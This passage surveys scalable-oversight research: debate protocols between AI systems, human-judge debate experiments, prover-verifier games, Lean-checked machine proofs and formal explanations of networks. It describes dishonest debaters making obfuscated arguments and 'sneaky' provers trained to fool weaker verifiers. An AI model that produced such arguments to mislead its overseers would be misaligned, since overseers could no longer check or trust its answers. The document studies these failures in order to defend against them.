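If an expert's confidence comes from experience, a judge might do better to examine that experience than to demand an argument. This is impractical in a standard debate. A debater could claim that a rule of thumb had worked on the first half of all the examples she had seen and on the second half, and invite her opponent to dispute either claim. But neither a person nor a trained network remembers each example and how well the rule did on it.

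Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, also known as imitative generalisation, to deal with this. Barnes explained it to Filan with an example in which people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label photographs. They can learn from a set of labelled pictures, but every husky in it is standing in snow. A network trained on these pictures might learn that snow means husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

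Under Christiano's method, the computer instead searches for the best written guide to dog breeds. People follow each guide to label the pictures whose breeds are known, and they also say how plausible they find the guide itself. In the usual notation of probability, the search looks for the guide z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the guide z before they see the pictures, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its correct label, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that someone using the guide would give that label. Σ means adding up over all the pictures. The guide "huskies stand in snow" may fit the known pictures exactly as well as "huskies are big, fluffy, wolf-like dogs". But if people find the second guide 100 times more plausible, it scores higher by log 100, or about 4.6.

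People then use the winning guide to label new pictures, and a network learns to imitate them. Generalizing from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones therefore depends on what people find plausible, not on whatever pattern the network happened to pick up. For physics, the guide might include the advice that, for a certain type of problem, using energy usually gives the right answer more easily than using forces. A debater could then cite this advice without proving it, because it would already have been tested in a single pass through the evidence.

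People's sense of what is plausible can be wrong. The nurses in the neonatal unit used some signs of infection that were the opposite of those in adults, and a committee of doctors might have called such a rule absurd. Enough evidence can correct this kind of mistake. If people consider a rule 1,000 times less plausible than its rival, but it assigns twice the probability to the outcome of each recorded case, it will overtake the rival after ten cases.

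The practical obstacles are greater. A guide to everything a large network has learned would be far too long to read, so people would need help from debaters to assess even parts of it. The computer would also have to search through an immense number of possible guides. Barnes said in 2021 that neither she nor Christiano had a version that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right. She saw the central difficulty as finding a form for the guide that people can understand and that performs about as well as a neural network.

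Nobody knows whether such a form exists for most superhuman skills. Delavari and colleagues' short lesson on telling men's retinas from women's was roughly a very small guide of this kind, and the people who took it still did far worse than the best network. A judge who insisted on a guide that people could follow would have to give up much of the network's accuracy until someone put into words what it detects.

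## Protocols meant to make a stronger system's answers checkable

In the physics debates, the judge could not tell a long, sound argument from an obfuscated one, in which neither side can find the mistake. Several computer scientists have since tried to design better protocols, which are fixed rules for what each system must write and what the judge must read. They want to prove mathematically when a protocol works, as cryptographers do for protocols that keep messages secret. Other researchers have tested debates with real judges, or trained models to write answers that a weaker model can check.

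### Rewriting a machine's work in human steps

These protocols can work only if people can judge the steps of a machine's reasoning. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, who have designed several of them, argue in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that a version of the reasoning with steps people can judge should always exist. Their argument relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, a conjecture that a simple standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. This means a task of t steps might grow to t² or t³ steps, but not to 2ᵗ. Whatever an AI system does is a computation, and so is human judgement. If the thesis holds, a person could therefore do the system's work in her own way with only polynomially more steps.

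The thesis puts no limit on the exponent, however. If t machine steps become t² human ones, 1,000 become a million. If they become t⁵, 1,000 become 10^15, and a person judging one step per second would need about 32 million years. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that the human version may be far too long for any system to write out. They imagine a language model that has learned a shortcut from its training data. The model applies the shortcut in a few steps, but a version that people could judge might be as long as the whole training set.

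A much shorter version exists, since a clerk could repeat the network's multiplications one by one. This would confirm that the network gives a certain answer, but not that the answer is right. To judge whether to trust the shortcut, the clerk would need the evidence it came from.

### What a judge can decide

Irving had proposed debate with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They treated it as a game and used complexity theory to work out how much a judge could learn from it. Complexity theory sorts questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. In the table, "reasonable" means polynomial in the length of the question.

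| Help the judge has | Class | Questions she can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Those she can answer herself in a reasonable time |
| One adviser who supplies evidence | NP | Those where a "yes" comes with evidence she can check in a reasonable time, such as the factors of a large number |
| Two debaters with unlimited computing power | PSPACE | Those a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took |
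| The same debaters, with cross-examination | NEXP | Those where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, as long as each step is easy to check |
| Two debaters with limited computing power | MA | Those where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check, allowing for random tests and a small chance of error |

Go with a limit on the number of moves is an example of a PSPACE problem. Suppose one debater says that Black can force a win from a certain position and the other denies it. They play the game out, and the judge, who needs no sense of strategy, counts the territory at the end. If the claim is true, the first debater has a winning reply to every move the second one tries. After watching a few hundred moves, the judge can trust a conclusion about an astronomical number of possible games.

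The judge can trust the outcome of a debate only if both debaters play perfectly, which is why the theoretical result assumes unlimited computing power. Two copies of KataGo debating one of the encircled groups described earlier might both miss the capture, and the judge would then accept the false claim.

Barnes and Christiano extended the result from PSPACE to NEXP by adding cross-examination. They never expected debaters to have unlimited power, but they hoped that a system's learned concepts would let it handle problems whose human-readable arguments were exponentially long, with the debaters unpacking only the parts the judge wanted to see. After the physics experiments, they called this hope "overly optimistic" and concluded that, with limited debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which are roughly those whose proof the debaters could have checked in full themselves.

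### Pointing to one wrong step

A judge may not have time to read a complete argument, even when the systems can write one out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol for this case. It covers tasks that people can describe as a list of instructions, some of which require human judgement.

One such task is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions might be to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. An AI system could follow them by predicting, for each study, whether an expert would call it flawed. The protocol then has three steps:

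1. The first system writes out everything it did, including each predicted judgement.
2. The second system points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge examines only that step. If it is wrong, the second system wins. Otherwise, the first one does.

If the review needed 2,000 judgements, a person would make only one of them, and would still make only one if the task were longer. An honest system needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called doubly efficient because it requires little work from both the honest system and the judge. Obfuscation does not arise because the objector can predict how a person would judge every step and so find the false one.

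People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so a second version of the protocol allows for uncertain judgements. The first system states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. If the second system disputes one of these probabilities, the judge repeatedly asks people the question and checks whether the stated probability is close enough to how often they say yes.

Human judges are needed mainly during training, when the two systems learn by playing against each other. Once the systems are in use, people accept the first system's answer unless the second points out a flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to checking laws. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted state laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without realising how much. An opponent with equal legal skill could have pointed to those phrases.

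A judge may need to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits, or binary digits, the judge has to read. Suppose a computation consists of a million simple operations, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that it says is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to identify the operation, since 2^20 is roughly a million, and three more for its two inputs and its result. A computation of a billion operations would add only about ten bits. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and it measures only how much the judge reads, not how hard it is to judge.

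The 2023 protocol has a different weakness because it requires the first system to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. For a large piece of software, the system would have to document how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. It could not do this for a learned shortcut that stands for a whole training set.

### Unpacking only the disputed step

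A recursive debate would avoid writing out most of the steps in a full human-readable solution. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which can be broken into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full human version would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, the first system writes out only its own 1,000 steps, and a second system picks one to dispute. The first system breaks that step into 1,000 human steps, the second picks one of these, and the judge examines it. The debate uses about 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level, it would use about 3,000 instead of a billion.

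This works only if the objector knows which step is wrong. In the 2023 protocol it can always find that step, but a system's own steps may include some that neither system can check, such as claims about the factors of RSA-2048. If neither knows which of the 1,000 steps is false, they may have to unpack all of them, which brings the total back to a million.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting the objector test whether its opponent can answer questions of the disputed kind. In the factoring example, the objector multiplies two large primes it has chosen and gives only the product to a fresh copy of its opponent. If the copy claims to know which ranges contain a factor, the objector can prove it wrong. However, the copy may detect that the new number differs from the original and answer that it does not know. The test also cannot be used on some problems built from cryptographic functions,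 because nobody can feasibly make up solved examples of them.

### Estimating instead of finding the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which the objector no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one for the next round and says whether the estimate is too low or too high. It gains points if it is right about the direction, in proportion to the size of the error, and loses points if it is wrong. Each round also compares the estimator's new figures with its previous ones, and in the last round a person judges a claim directly.

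Suppose an argument has a million steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The prover splits the argument into ten parts. The estimator gives each part a 10 per cent chance of containing the mistake, and a 100 per cent chance that exactly one of them does. It can therefore conclude with certainty that the argument fails, although each part is probably sound. After six such splits, a single step remains, and the estimator gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being false.

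The prover challenges the estimator's probability for this step as too low. When the prover is right, as it nearly always is, it gains a millionth of a point. Once in a million debates, it has picked the false step and loses almost a whole point. Its average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives it the advantage it had in ordinary recursive debate.

The work proves that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win whatever the estimator does. It also proves that some estimator, using a bounded amount of extra computation, can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average. The proof constructs this estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because it consults the true answers at every stage. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. The bound on the estimator's size is also large. If each claim splits into q parts, the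 bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

A suitable argument is one that the authors call stable. If each of the smaller claims has at most a chance ε of being changed, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

and the argument is more stable the smaller the number ρ is. Suppose that 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. To destroy the majority, someone would have to overturn 50 of the 200. If these are picked at random, each has a one in four chance of being overturned, and the majority is certain to disappear. Certainty is four times one in four, so ρ is 4. Now take a claim that rests on ten smaller ones, all of which must be true. Overturning one at random is enough to defeat it, though each has only a one in ten chance of being overturned, so ρ is 10.

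The protocol needs stability because an estimator could otherwise win unfairly by being slightly too pessimistic about each of many true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate that training takes on the order of ρ^d debates to give the systems a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. For five rounds, this is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition.

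The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. This is safe, but a judge may have to turn down an answer that both systems have identified as correct. The authors think people should be suspicious anyway of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, so the authors suggest that systems could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for the rest.

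Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She said her concern had always been how to tell them from honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples, and she found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, though the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

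She also saw reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might turn out to be hard to construct for most questions, and the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by using more independent lines of evidence. A protocol might also be able to identify when a debater would have spotted any flaw in an argument. Even this would not cover everything a model has learned. For example, a model might learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without ever seeing a translation. It could then translate a sentence correctly without having a short argument for why the translation is right.

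### Checking one system without an opponent

Debate has other requirements that may be hard to meet. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that it needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They wanted a single untrusted system to convince the judge. Theorists have known since the early 1990s that this is possible for anything in PSPACE if the system has enough computing power and the task has an exact mathematical definition. The method fails when a task depends on human judgement, which nobody can write as a formula. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out a general solution, because if the outcome depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

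Chen and colleagues therefore consider tasks whose outcome stays the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers, and the sample need not grow with the number of judgements in the task. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make many tasks this robust. A second version needs only one query, but it requires the source of answers to follow a simple kind of algebraic formula. A database can be put in this form, but no such formula is known for human judgement.

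The condition is close to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, and to Barnes and Christiano's earlier conclusion about arguments that survive a few errors. It may be a limit on checking by sample in general rather than a weakness of one design. The new method also doesn't help with learned shortcuts, because the system still has to carry out the whole task in a form that calls on human judgement.

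### Debates with real judges

The best-known experiments use a simpler format than any of these protocols. Two debaters defend different answers to a question about a story, and a judge who cannot read the whole story chooses between them, often using quotations that a program has verified.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that arguments written by people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and a weaker language model acting as judge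 improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

These are large gains, but the debaters' advantage was mostly that they could see the text. A debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting a sentence from it, but a physicist has no equivalent evidence to quote for a sense of which method will work. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat the single adviser throughout, but when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

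Barnes would like experiments with well-trained judges who study each question in depth. She would also ask whether debate leads to the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By that standard, the judges' 88 per cent accuracy is poor. Another researcher in the same discussion thought most experiments since hers had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

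### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also change how a single model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first showed how a language model writes when it is trained on school maths problems and rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate. They had the most trouble with problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

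The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles, writing correct solutions that would convince the verifier in the "helpful" role and incorrect ones that would do so in the "sneaky" role. A solution that the verifier found less convincing than average received a reward of −1 in either role. A solution that scored 0.8 above average received 0.8 if it was correct or incorrect as the role required, and −0.8 otherwise. The next round's verifier also trained on the latest sneaky solutions.

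Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the model's solutions had been before this training, and much more often correct. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In a pilot study with design flaws, people also seemed to find these mistakes harder to spot. The method worked when training the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

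*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved 80 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax and suggested that a model might avoid it by keeping its own working separate from the proof it shows to the checker.

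Kim and Lee tried a version of this with two models. They trained one, the solver, only to get correct answers. They then trained the other, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and during training it lost points for making a wrong answer especially convincing.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
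| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the comparison in the last row may be unfair. That model could not work out the answer before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low score. They used small models and did not ask people to check the solutions, reporting only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

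Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" because it gave the same answer as the solver in 99.8 per cent of cases. The term does not mean that the translation reports how the solver reached that answer. The translation can still justify the answer to a checker if a suitable argument exists. Both studies used school maths problems, where a correct answer nearly always has a derivation of a few lines. Neither study required a model to justify an answer that has no short derivation.

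## Machine-written proofs that are verified before they are understood

The verifier that Kim and Lee trained was a small language model, and it could still accept a wrong solution that was clever enough. Mathematicians have a stricter checker called a proof assistant, a program that tests every step of a formally written proof against fixed logical rules, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In 2026, AI companies began to publish proofs of famous open problems that proof assistants had verified but few people could follow.

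### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these proofs are written for a proof assistant called Lean. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) shows how Lean works using a small theorem about whole numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first uses a rule from Lean's library to combine the two assumptions into a ≤ c. It then applies a second rule, that any number no greater than c is also no greater than c + 1.

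Lean treats a proof as a program. For example, the rule that ≤ is transitive works like a function that takes a proof of a ≤ b and a proof of b ≤ c and returns a proof of a ≤ c. If the second input is a proof of c ≤ b instead, Lean rejects it because it has the wrong type. Authors usually write commands called tactics rather than writing the program by hand. Some tactics search for steps automatically. Lean turns the tactics into a complete program called the proof term, which a small part of Lean called the kernel then checks.

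The search for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily large and hard to understand. If it goes wrong, the kernel rejects the term it produces. A user has to trust the kernel and the basic axioms, but not the system that found the proof.

The kernel checks only that the proof fits the statement. If an author means to assume a ≤ b but also types b < a by mistake, no numbers satisfy both conditions, so any conclusion follows and Lean will accept a proof that a = 7. Lean's conventions can also mislead a newcomer. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0. To know what a Lean proof has established, a person must read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and check that the author hasn't added axioms or used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

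Studying a result's formal statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published a document containing ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can study the formal statements and skip most of the rest.

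### The Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together found such a breakdown some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

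The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them, known as C and D, say that a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on it, and OpenAI says its Lean code proves both. The wording of these statements matters a great deal. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force. Anyone can invent a flow u that conserves volume and speeds up without limit, set p to zero, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. This solves the equation up to the moment of breakdown. The hard part is to keep f smooth at that moment as well. If the formal statement had left out this condition, the proof would have been easy and settled nothing.

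It helps if someone other than the solver writes down what has to be proved. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives an independent Lean version of all four statements, so mathematicians can compare OpenAI's version with it.

Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But OpenAI also published a paper for people to read, and its proof differs from the one in the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, first show how this can happen with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof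 based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the argument ChatGPT had been given was wrong.

They found similar mismatches in the Navier-Stokes work. One step limits how sharply the solution of a smaller equation can vary, given how smooth its input is. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different limit from the one in the paper, by a different method.

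Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Still, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper, which is what a reader would study to learn why the flow breaks down.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably translate every mathematical text into Lean without changing its meaning, because ordinary mathematical writing can be ambiguous in arbitrarily complicated ways. People can still compare an individual paper with its code line by line, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

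### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI followed this on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an announcement of 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. The same unreleased model had produced most of the manuscripts while working through about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers and warned that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

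OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the results verified in Lean first.

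Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The failures would matter most for judging the unchecked manuscripts. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing false proof for 2 per cent of the rest. It would have 374 apparent solutions, of which 74, or about one in five, would be false. If every proof were checked in Lean, Lean would reject the false ones, and the number of failures would no longer affect how far to trust the rest.

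Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has promoted the use of Lean among mathematicians, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. By late November, no one had published a count of the unformalised results that outside experts had confirmed.

OpenAI's later claims are even harder to assess. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is released. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture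 about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, adds that researchers have verified the solution, but it takes this from another newspaper and doesn't say how they verified it.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Even mathematicians who accept the Navier-Stokes result say they have learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought the 166-page manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes how a senior colleague tried to read one of the October papers on a favourite problem of his and could make no sense of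 it. Opinions differ from paper to paper, though. According to Infobae, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted that the papers he looked at did better at citing other authors.

Mathematicians had a similar dispute half a century ago over the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest such map, so no such map exists. The calculation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

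In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem rested partly on an experiment, because mathematicians had to trust that the computer had worked properly. Later work dealt with most of this worry. Another team found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a complete proof verified by Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. But the mathematician William Thurston thought few people had doubted the result, and that critics objected because they wanted to understand why four colours are enough. The verified proof did not give them that understanding.

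Appel and Haken could at least explain their strategy, since they devised it themselves and used the machine only to check cases. In the Navier-Stokes work, the strategy also came from the machine. OpenAI can describe the solution in outline, as a vortex that stretches like spaghetti and shrinks while it speeds up, but that description doesn't explain why the terms of the equation balance.

A result can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had spared him some technical difficulties in his work. He also told the Financial Times, according to 72news.ru, that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. It has not yet passed verification, so work that relies on it could fail in the same way as the two manuscripts that depended on the one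 with the sign error. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London objects to relying on proofs that nobody understands, even when they are correct. She says mathematics has never been only about proving results, and that mathematicians also need to know why those results are true.

### Turning machine proofs into readable ones

If a proof exists in Lean, an AI system can rewrite it any number of times, and Lean's kernel will catch any step that the rewriting breaks. Researchers already use this to shorten proofs. According to Aryal, a system called ProofOptimizer more than halved the length of machine-written proofs of competition problems.

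But a short proof can still be hard to follow. Mathematicians usually make a long argument manageable by dividing it into lemmas, intermediate results that they prove once and then reuse. To measure how well AI systems do this, Aryal compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with mathlib, a large collection of Lean proofs written mostly by people. He calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved only once, and what share of that saving the author had achieved. The share was 73 per cent for mathlib and 31 per cent for OpenAI's proofs.

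An argument of 50 steps that occurs ten times in a proof takes 500 steps if it is written out each time. Stated once as a lemma, it takes 50 steps plus ten one-step references, or 60 in all, which saves 440. An author who achieves 73 per cent of this saving ends up with about 179 steps, and one who achieves 31 per cent ends up with about 364.

OpenAI's proofs also contain many unnecessary intermediate claims. Removing these claims made 40 per cent of the proofs shorter, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. Part of the difference comes from automatic tactics, which OpenAI's model uses more often. In proofs without these tactics, the two savings were closer, at 55 and 86 per cent. Mathlib is also unusually polished, so it is a demanding standard. None of these figures measures whether a mathematician would understand a reorganised proof better.

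OpenAI has taken some steps to make the manuscripts more readable. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read. So far, there is no good evidence that an AI system can rewrite a proof of this kind so that experts learn the idea behind it.

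Translating a proof into Lean has helped a mathematician understand it, though he already understood most of it. In late 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem whose proof was so intricate that he wasn't sure it was right. A team led by Johan Commelin translated the proof into Lean over the next year and a half, asking him questions as they went. Scholze said this process had shown him what made the proof work. But it relied on his being able to answer the team's questions, and a model that found a proof without reporting how may not be able to do that.

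### Extracting a skill as a program

Some AI safety researchers hope that, because a small program can check a proof that nobody understands, people might be able to use a powerful system's work without understanding or trusting the system. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Engineers would train a neural network to do a task. AI tools would then extract what it had learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program and prove that the program met a formal specification. People would use software to check the proof, then run the program and discard the network.

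The extraction step works for very simple skills. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained small networks on 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and built a system to turn each network into a short Python program. A network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit has to store only whether it is carrying a 1. Its internal activity therefore falls into two clusters, which a program can replace with a variable that is either 0 or 1. The system produced correct programs for 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve by writing a program directly. The researchers tested the programs but did not formally prove them correct.

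Other researchers have proved things about a network without extracting a program from it. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. For four numbers between 0 and 63, trying all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs establishes the network's exact accuracy. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that the accuracy was at least a certain value, and found that they needed to understand how the network worked to write them. The shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy. Much of the loss came from small irregularities in the weights, which had no pattern that a proof could summarise and added up from step to step. A network like KataGo's has millions of weights, and a proof about it would have the same problem on a far larger scale.

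Writing a program and its proof is easier when someone has already written a formal specification. In 2025 Tegmark and another group of researchers tested ordinary language models on this task, using more than 12,000 specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of those written for Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and on 27 per cent of those written for Lean. These figures are a year old, and today's models would probably do better.

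### Goals that nobody can state formally

The most serious objection to the proposal is that hardly any goals people care about have a formal specification. Suppose a hospital wants software that recognises pneumonia from X-rays. Engineers can state precisely that the diagnosis must not change if every pixel becomes up to 1 per cent brighter, and they can prove this for some networks. They can't state as precisely that the patient has pneumonia, because that is a fact about her lungs and the program receives only pixels. A specification would need a mathematical model of how lungs, diseases and X-ray machines produce images, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

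Even a goal that concerns only software depends on such a model. In Yudkowsky's example, a program solves a Rubik's cube while using the computer's memory to send phone signals. A proof that the program always solves the cube can be correct and still leave out the signals, because they depend on the physics of the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with narrower rules that engineers can state exactly, such as a rule that a computer chip will run only software with a valid digital permit. Such proofs could help contain a dangerous system, but they would not help anyone decide whether its advice about a patient or a loan was good.

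In games such as Go, by contrast, a specification is easy to write because the rules define a win precisely, but the proofs are usually far too long.

### Explanations for a program to read

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has tried to find a way to explain formally why a neural network behaves as it does. The explanation would be weaker than a proof and written for another program to use. Nobody would have to read it, so it could be as long as the network and use concepts that no person has.

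Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). For any two quantities X and Y inside a network,

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. A proof would have to establish its value, but the researchers assume it is zero until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a network does something harmful only when two of its units are active at once, and each is active on one input in 1,000. Assuming zero covariance, the first estimate is that this happens on one input in a million. If someone then points out that both units respond to the same phrase, which accounts for half the cases in which the first unit is active, the estimate rises to at least one in 2,000. Unlike a proof, such an argument can turn out to be misleading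 when more facts emerge.

The center hopes to use these explanations to notice when a system gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason. In its standard example, a camera guards a diamond in a vault, and the screen normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the screen looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for the image. A program that tracked the explanation could raise an alarm even if nobody could read the explanation itself.

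This work is still mostly theory. The researchers have not found a general method that turns an explanation into a reliable estimate, and they do not know whether a compact explanation exists for everything a network does. In January 2026 the center published, as a challenge, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. The center had good explanations for some of the smallest. One network it could not yet explain has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

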